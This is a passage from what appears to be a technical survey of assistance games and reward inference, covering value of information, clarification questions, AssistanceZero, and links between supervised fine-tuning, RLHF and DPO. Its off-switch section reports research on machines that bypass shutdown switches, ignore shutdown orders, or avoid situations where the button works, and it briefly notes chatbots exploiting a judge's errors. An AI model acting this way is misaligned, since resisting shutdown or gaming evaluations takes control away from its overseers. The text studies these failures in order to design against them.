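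Solving the game exactly is difficult, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn. One simplification is that the machine needs to remember nothing about the past except its current probabilities for θ. But the optimal solution also prescribes how the person should act, and designers can't program her to follow it.

### When asking beats acting

Suppose an assistant has watched the lunch walks and is deciding whether to order the woman a doughnut. It gives a 70% probability to her liking doughnuts and 30% to her trying to give them up. The order is worth 4 units to her if she likes them and −6 if she is trying to give them up. Answering a question takes attention worth 0.5 units to her, and she answers truthfully.

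| Her goal | Order at once | Do nothing | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes doughnuts (70%) | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| She is giving them up (30%) | −6 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0 | 2.3 |

A machine that only maximises the average reward orders the doughnut, but asking is better by 1.3 units. Before subtracting the cost of the question, the gain is 1.8, which is the *value of information*:

value of information = E[value of the best action after the answer] − value of the best action now

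An answer has value only if it might change what the assistant does. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.5, the question is worthwhile when the probability that she likes doughnuts is between 12.5% and about 92%. Outside that range, the assistant should act on its best guess.

The calculation changes if she can easily correct a mistake. Suppose she can send an unwanted doughnut back, losing 1 unit in total. Ordering at once is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 on average, slightly more than asking.

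### Teaching by example

A person who knows that the machine is learning from her has a reason to choose informative actions, even if they are not the best way to do the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

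Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is choosing this way concludes that θ could be anything below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

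They also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid while it learned by maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive one visited each area of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, robots performed better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

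### The danger of assuming that people teach

A robot can learn more from people who are teaching it if it takes their teaching into account, but it may be wrong about whether they are teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who is only trying to get where she is going, does so half the time, while a *pedagogic* person always does, to show the robot that it is allowed.

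Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. That probability falls to one third if the robot assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching. If she is in fact literal, a robot that assumes she is teaching has ruled out something that may well be true.

Milli and Dragan prove that interpreting a literal person as a teacher is never better than interpreting a teacher literally, whatever the task. Let U(person, robot) be the shared payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic:

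U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through grids where stepping on some colours of tile lost them points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while the others also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. The literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so in statistical terms. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that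 this hurts the pedagogic robot more. Having the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was did not help.

### Settling the goal in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for the pedagogic robot. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

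Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of b, and the person places a block at the side. A literal person does this every time if she wants the wide shape, but only half the time if she wants the tall one. The literal robot's probability for the wide shape therefore rises to:

2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the wide shape becomes impossible. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get the wide shape, whatever she does.

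When a robot expects the person to teach it, it reasons one level further. Someone who wants the tall shape can make that obvious by putting her block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. Their procedure needs no long-range planning about what the robot might learn. However, the robot becomes certain only in the limit where the person is perfectly rational, and the test was a calculation on the block example, without human participants.

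If people want the wide shape 20% of the time, the robots build the right shape this often:

| | Person acts literally | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she acts literally | 80% | 80% |
| Robot assumes she teaches | 60% | 100% |

These figures follow the same order as Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pedagogic robot does worse with a literal person because, when she wants the tall shape, she puts a block at the side half the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives the person more control, since she can get either shape once she knows how it interprets her moves. That makes it better suited to a regular user, who can learn the convention, than to a stranger.

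### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with a handful of goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. They work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, which allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

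PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did poorly. Most of its guesses early in training about where to put a block were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by preventing the person from building.

Their own method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the result of each move, but here the result depends on the hidden plan and on what the person does next. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both:

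1. A simulated person builds a house from the training set, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan.
2. At each step, a neural network reads the history of the game and makes four predictions. They are the assistant's best action, the expected return, the block at each position in the finished house, and the person's next action.
3. A search program uses these predictions to simulate different courses of action, then chooses one.
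4. After a batch of games, training moves the first prediction towards the search program's choices and the other three towards what actually happened.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved network.

The method depends on a realistic simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates with real players, including these four:

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real players' actions | House completed after 20 minutes |
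|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 71% |
| Behavioural cloning plus search | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real players | – | 95% |

The simulated people trained only to earn points built much faster than real players and acted differently. The cloned player predicted individual actions best, but its small errors compounded and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combination of cloning and search, which was nearly as accurate and built at a realistic speed.

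They compared the resulting assistant with two others, modelled on the usual training of language models. One learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other received further supervised fine-tuning on recordings of an expert human assistant. The results with the simulated person, on houses not used in training, were:

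| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2% |
| Prediction plus fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same simulated person. But it also did well with real people, who each built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

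Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and a judge could hardly tell whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. The experiment therefore shows that an assistance game can beat imitation, but does not show whether it can beat RLHF. The imitation baseline was also fairly weak, since the expert had assisted in only about nine recorded games.

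Points in this game were based on how closely the building matched an exact plan, and few people could write such a plan for what they want from a chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots on written descriptions of tasks, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. A chatbot trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, but it could also learn to exploit the judge's errors.

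### When a language model should ask

Current language models rarely ask for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. As the descriptions went from very detailed to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. The three OpenAI models in the study asked for clarification in only 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of turns.

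One remedy is to train a model to judge when a question is worth asking. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, told a model how many points it would lose for each question and for each word in its answer. It could guess what the user meant, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. Asking a question or giving a longer answer is worthwhile when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty. Models that only received the penalties in their instructions mostly ignored them. After training on simulated conversations, the model adjusted its behaviour to the penalties, including ones it had not met in training.

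In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the value of information during the conversation, with no extra training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected benefit of asking exceeds that of acting at once.

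They tested this method, called REVOIR, on simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as a system that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

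In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct a wrong answer. With a small language model, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. More general reasoning did not replace the calculation. With more time to reason, GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions, but its answers did not consistently improve. All the users in these tests were simulated, so the drawbacks and benefits may differ for real people.

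The calculation also needs realistic probabilities. If the assistant in the doughnut example were 95% sure that she likes them when the evidence supported only 70%, it would value the question at 0.3 units, less than it loses by asking, and order at once. Poelitz and colleagues show how hard it is for a person to make up for such overconfidence. They had 210 people, divided into groups, judge recorded moves in the puzzle under different conditions. A group that could not see the board and read only the AI system's usual messages accepted 78% of wrong moves. Another group that could not see the board read messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong moves. It accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of correct ones. But the researchers had added the doubt knowing which moves were wrong. Doubts based on the model's own uncertainty were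 poorly targeted and could do more harm than good.

### The off-switch argument

An order to stop is also information about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this to argue that a machine unsure of its goal has a reason to let people switch it off. The machine can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. With U as the value of the action to her and π(U) as the probability that she allows it, the machine's incentive to wait is:

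Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the assistant plans to order the doughnut, which has a 70% chance of being worth 4 and a 30% chance of being worth −6. Acting at once is worth 1.0. If she always makes the right decision, waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because she stops every bad order. The incentive is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, the same as the value of the question, because the switch works like a question with no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person the incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the action might be either good or bad.

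A person who sometimes presses the switch by mistake weakens the argument. If she makes the wrong decision with the same probability in both cases, the machine does better to bypass the switch once her error rate exceeds the following limits:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 39% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 14% |
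| 99% | 3.9 | 1.5% |

The incentive therefore weakens as the machine becomes more confident, even when that confidence comes from having learned the person's goal well. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a machine that first receives a message about her preferences. If she can make mistakes, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

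Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible about the person's goal, because it would then be of little use. In the researchers' simulations, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They acknowledge that, in their model, the machine can learn about the goal only from the switch. If it could learn in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

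### When the true goal is missing

The argument also assumes that the machine's set of possible goals includes the right one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when it doesn't. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the machine calculates 2 + 52θ.

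With the error, the machine values the risky action at 2 or 54 and always takes it. If someone orders it to shut down, which is worth 0, it treats the order as a human mistake and ignores it, because no value of θ in its formula makes shutting down the best choice. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the loss is 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

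More evidence does not help such a machine, because it initially gave the true goal a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The off-switch theorem requires the machine's probabilities to be correct, so it does not apply here. Carey argues that the theorem therefore fails when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch.

He then considers several repairs. If the machine has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. This gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct machine switch itself off. Setting the reward equal to what the machine would have received by continuing removes that incentive, but then any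 small benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the machine avoid it.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance game leads to safe shutdown under four conditions, including that the machine can shut down, that the person never requests a shutdown unnecessarily, and that the machine knows everything the person has observed. The last condition would often fail in practice, since people may press the switch because they have noticed something the machine has missed. Carey recommends looking for designs that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works correctly even if the rest contains errors.

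## Using demonstrations, comparisons and inferred rewards together

A household robot may get several kinds of evidence about the same goal. Its owner might demonstrate a task, pick the better of two plans, and push the robot's arm away from a vase. Each kind can correct some of the errors left by the others if the robot interprets each one properly.

### One rule for several kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues treat all three as noisily rational choices. They differ in the options the person has and in the robot behaviour that each option stands for:

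| What the person does | Her options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every course of action she could have taken | That course of action |
| Compares two plans | The two plans | That plan |
| Pushes the arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |

If the choices are independent of one another once the reward function is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

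P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = Π [exp(βᵢ R(cᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ R(c))]

The sum for each choice i runs over the options available for that choice. Each kind of evidence can have its own βᵢ, because a person may be better at comparing plans than at demonstrating them.

In the earlier Bayesian example, an extra five minutes of walking lowered the woman's reward by either 0.5 or 1.5 units, and her ten walks raised the probability of the smaller value from 50% to 57%. At β = 1, two more pieces of evidence change it as follows:

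| Evidence | Its probability if the cost is 0.5 | Its probability if the cost is 1.5 | Updated probability that the cost is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|

| She picks a 20-minute walk over a 10-minute one | 0.27 | 0.05 | 88% |
| She changes her phone's route from the long road to the short one | 0.62 | 0.82 | 85% |

The single comparison changes the estimate more than the ten walks do, because she would be very unlikely to give that answer at the higher cost. But if she answers such questions carelessly, with β = 0.2, the same answer should raise the probability only from 57% to 63%. A learner that misjudges the relative reliability of its sources will give one kind of evidence too much weight. The independence assumption can also fail, for example if she chose a route on Monday and repeated it out of habit all week, since her five walks are then closer to one independent choice than to five.

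The same formula can help a learner decide what to ask for. In simulations on small grids, Jeon and colleagues let a learner request either a demonstration or a comparison at each of ten steps. Demonstrations were more useful at first and comparisons later. Using both led to better behaviour on new grids than demonstrations alone, and took fewer requests than comparisons alone. A demonstration picks out one course of action from perhaps thousands, so it can rule out many reward functions at once. A comparison supplies at most one bit of information, but the learner can choose a pair that resolves a remaining uncertainty. The simulated person never made a mistake, so the best order might differ for real people.

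### When the learner gets the options wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Multiplying probabilities makes this error worse. Suppose the robot considers two equally likely reward functions, one that favours the flashy packet by 1 unit and one that favours the cheap packet by 1 unit. At β = 1, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds of the first by e, or about 2.7. After five purchases, the robot is more than 99% sure that she prefers the flashy packet. If someone then shows her both packets, she must pick the cheap one five times to bring the odds back to even.

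To see which mistakes matter most, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person giving demonstrations on four grids with patches of lava. The person picked the best demonstration from her own set of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. Regret is the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options:

| Best option available to the person? | Robot's assumed options | Average regret |
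|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of hers | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of hers and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of hers and some others | 0.00 |
| No | All of hers and more | 0.23 |
| No | Some of hers and some others | 2.06 |

In every row the median regret was zero, so most mistakes about the options did no harm. The high average in the last row came from a few very bad cases, including one with a regret of 24.7. In such a case, the person can give only poor demonstrations and chooses the least bad one. If the robot assumes she had better options than she did and leaves out the worse ones, her choice looks like the worst available. The robot then infers the opposite of what she wants, for example that she prefers long routes through lava.

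Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, because including her worse options makes this reversal less likely. That would not help with the peanuts, though, where the robot mistakenly included a packet she hadn't seen. An explicit comparison avoids the problem because the learner itself shows her the options and doesn't have to assume what they are.

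### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

Even a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) contains something that can serve as a reward function. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is equivalent to a special case of inverse reinforcement learning.

A language model computes a score Q(s, a) for each possible next token a, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(Q). If V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all tokens, then:

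ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the maximum-entropy model, Q is the immediate reward r plus the value of the text that results, s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Combining the two equations gives:

ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The log probability of each token is therefore a reward plus a potential-shaping term with V as the potential. For the earlier three-token answer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the shaped rewards are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11.

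The proof assumes that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, that each token has only one possible result, and that the method doesn't penalise complicated reward functions. These assumptions suit text generation fairly well. But the proof shows very little about what the writers of the examples intended, because any policy of this form has a reward that explains it. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code has a reward that favours insecure code. This is like explaining the lunch walks by saying that the woman wanted to do exactly what she did. The reward is also unique only up to potential shaping, so it may favour the wrong behaviour if the task changes.

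Li and colleagues used these rewards to train the models further. Because log probabilities are never positive, adding them up favours short answers. They therefore subtracted the log probabilities that a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT assigned to the same tokens. If the halfway copy assigned the three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards would become 0.51, 0 and 0.41. Reinforcement learning then increased the total reward of the model's own answers.

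The experiments used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, 100,000 example answers and no new prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting answers beat those of the SFT models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. Without the halfway copy, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%.

Training the model on its own answers exposes it to situations that the examples don't cover, which should reduce compounding errors. However, the reward favours whatever the model learned in the second half of SFT, including any bad habits. Language models wrote many of the examples, and another language model judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect a style that language models share.

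### Why learning a reward first can help

A similar question is why RLHF often works better than DPO when both learn from the same comparisons. DPO trains a policy on the comparisons directly, while RLHF first trains a reward model on them and then optimises a policy against it. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and new answers from the policy add none.

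Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first show why this is puzzling. Suppose every available reward model has the form ln π(y) for some policy π. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons then gives ln π̂(y), where π̂ is the policy that fitting directly to the comparisons would give. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of ln π̂(y) plus the entropy of the new policy, π. This sum equals −KL(π ‖ π̂), which is highest when π is π̂, so reinforcement learning just returns π̂. They prove a similar equivalence between RLHF and DPO when training uses a starting model and a penalty for moving away from it.

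To test this, they trained small language models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and DPO loss for both routes. In the direct route, the policy learned from the human comparisons. In the other, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second route won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the data grew. A round of training with the reward model even improved a policy that had already learned directly from the same comparisons.

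Swamy and colleagues then checked several possible explanations:

- Extra training was not the cause, since both routes used the same number of updates.
- If new answers simply made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped further. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But a reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the training answers came from a single model.
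- Reward models did predict unseen comparisons better than policies used as reward models, but this raises the question of why they learn better from the same data.

They argue that learning a reward function first can help because judging a solution is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to make the right turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the first step finds a simple reward function that fits the comparisons. The second step, training the policy, then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. Training a policy directly on the comparisons searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple reward function.

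If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the summaries were two words long, the reward model improved the result by about 1 percentage point at most. In the second test, they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The reward model did not improve this score, although further direct training still raised it slightly.

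Both results fit the account, but they come from small models on one kind of task, and very short summaries may differ from longer ones in other ways. The account also predicts that the gap should close with enough data, but it did not close with the data available. The account doesn't imply that the simple reward function is the right one either, since a preference for long answers is also simple.

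### Surpassing the demonstrator with rankings

Copying poor demonstrations usually produces a poor policy, but ranking the demonstrations can remove this limit. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) took demonstrations ranked from worst to best and fitted a reward function to pairs of them with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on that reward. On simulated robots and Atari games, the policy often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

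For example, suppose a robot falls over after 1, 2 and 3 metres in three runs. A learner that copies these runs learns to fall over somewhere in that range. A learner given the ranking of the runs can infer that walking farther is better and look for a way to walk 10 metres.

The learned reward may still extrapolate badly beyond the demonstrations. If the robot also leaned further forward in its better runs, a reward for leaning would fit the rankings as well as the intended reward does. Similarly, if drives at 30, 40 and 50 miles per hour are ranked with the fastest as best, the learned reward could rate 90 higher still.

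### One reward function for both kinds of data

In the usual RLHF procedure, demonstrations shape the starting model and comparisons shape the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, instead require a single reward function R to account for both:

maximise α L₁(π_R) + L₂(R), where π_R is the best policy for R

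L₁ is the log probability of the demonstrations under π_R, L₂ is the log probability of the comparisons under R, and α sets their relative weight. The best policy, π_R, maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model, as in RLHF. When α = 0, the demonstrations do not affect the reward function, and the method becomes ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning.

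The demonstrations can protect the reward function from a few unreliable comparisons. Suppose experts wrote answer A ten times and answer B ten times, and the only comparison between them favoured A. From the comparison alone, the best-fitting reward gap grows without limit, as in the earlier DPO example. If we count every record equally, start from a model that gives A and B equal probability, and set the penalty weight λ to 1, the joint objective becomes:

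10 ln σ(d) + 10 ln σ(−d) + ln σ(d)

It is highest where σ(d) = 11/21, so the reward gap d is only 0.10 and the policy gives A 52% of the time.

Li and colleagues report that their method outperformed RLHF and DPO on language tasks and simulated robots, particularly when good comparisons were scarce. Ibarz and colleagues had also found, in an earlier study of Atari games, that using demonstrations and comparisons together usually worked better than using either alone.

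But the joint objective assumes that the demonstrators and the judges have the same goal. If expert writers value accuracy and raters value friendliness, the reward function will be a compromise that depends on α. And if both groups share a mistake, combining their data will only reinforce it.

### Imitation plus reinforcement learning in driving

Human driving records contain few near-collisions, so a policy trained only to imitate them has few examples of how to respond to one. Lu, Fu and colleagues (*Imitation Is Not Enough*, 2022) trained a policy on over 100,000 miles of city driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning on simple safety rewards. In the most difficult test scenarios, this reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone.

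Reinforcement learning lets the policy learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, and imitation keeps its driving close to human driving. Designers therefore don't have to write a formula for every aspect of good driving. But the policy still depends on imitation where the safety rewards don't apply, and where the rewards and imitation conflict, the designers have to decide how much weight to give each. The same choice arises with RECAP and the other robot methods that add scores to recordings of successes and failures.

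### Learning to judge an expert's reasoning

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which requires a program that can check them. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward from worked solutions instead. Their method, R-AIRL, adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning:

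1. The language model writes its own solutions to the problems in the expert data.
2. A second network, the critic, learns to tell good solutions from bad ones. The good ones are the expert's solutions and any of the model's that reach the same final answer. The bad ones are the model's other solutions, and copies of the expert's with errors added.
3. The critic's probability D that a solution is good becomes a reward of ln[D / (1 − D)].
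4. Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn a higher reward, and the cycle repeats.

If the good examples came only from the expert and the bad ones only from the model, the critic could learn to tell them apart by writing style. Including examples from both sources in each group makes that shortcut less useful.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on school mathematics, science and medical questions. They tried versions of R-AIRL that scored only the end of each solution, every 15th token, or every token. R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, using the best version for each combination. Choosing the best version after seeing the results favours R-AIRL, since SFT had only one version. For Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems, scoring only the end gave 85.8% correct answers, scoring every token gave 38.4%, and SFT gave 70.1%.

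The critic could also pick from 16 attempts, which raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and locate the first error in faulty reasoning with up to 86.1% accuracy.

Like the method of Li, Vu and colleagues, R-AIRL trains the model on its own attempts, which ordinary SFT does not. But it still uses the expert's final answers as an answer key, so it would be harder to use for essays or advice. It also counts a solution with the right answer as good, even if the reasoning is faulty.

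### Asking about what a demonstration left out

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a different weakness of inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot may conclude that the distance doesn't matter, although she was just too busy with the cup to attend to it.

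Their model gives each feature of the task its own level of attention:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(path))

Here fᵢ is the path's total for feature i, θᵢ is how much she cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably she attends to it. We can infer only the product βᵢθᵢ from the demonstrations. If it is close to zero, she may not care about the feature or may not be attending to it.

The robot first measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulations in which a policy either pursues the feature or ignores it, and uses a language model's estimate of which features people are likely to care about. If the person seems to have neglected a feature, such as distance to the laptop, the robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the two sets of demonstrations, it gives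 each set more weight on the features the person was attending to in that set.

In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that these targeted requests recovered the reward function better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance.

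The method can only generate questions about features on its list. It may also miss a feature that barely varied for some other reason, for example because the laptop was always at the far end of the table. Asking about the laptop may also lead people to keep the cup further from it than they otherwise would, because the question suggests that the distance should matter.
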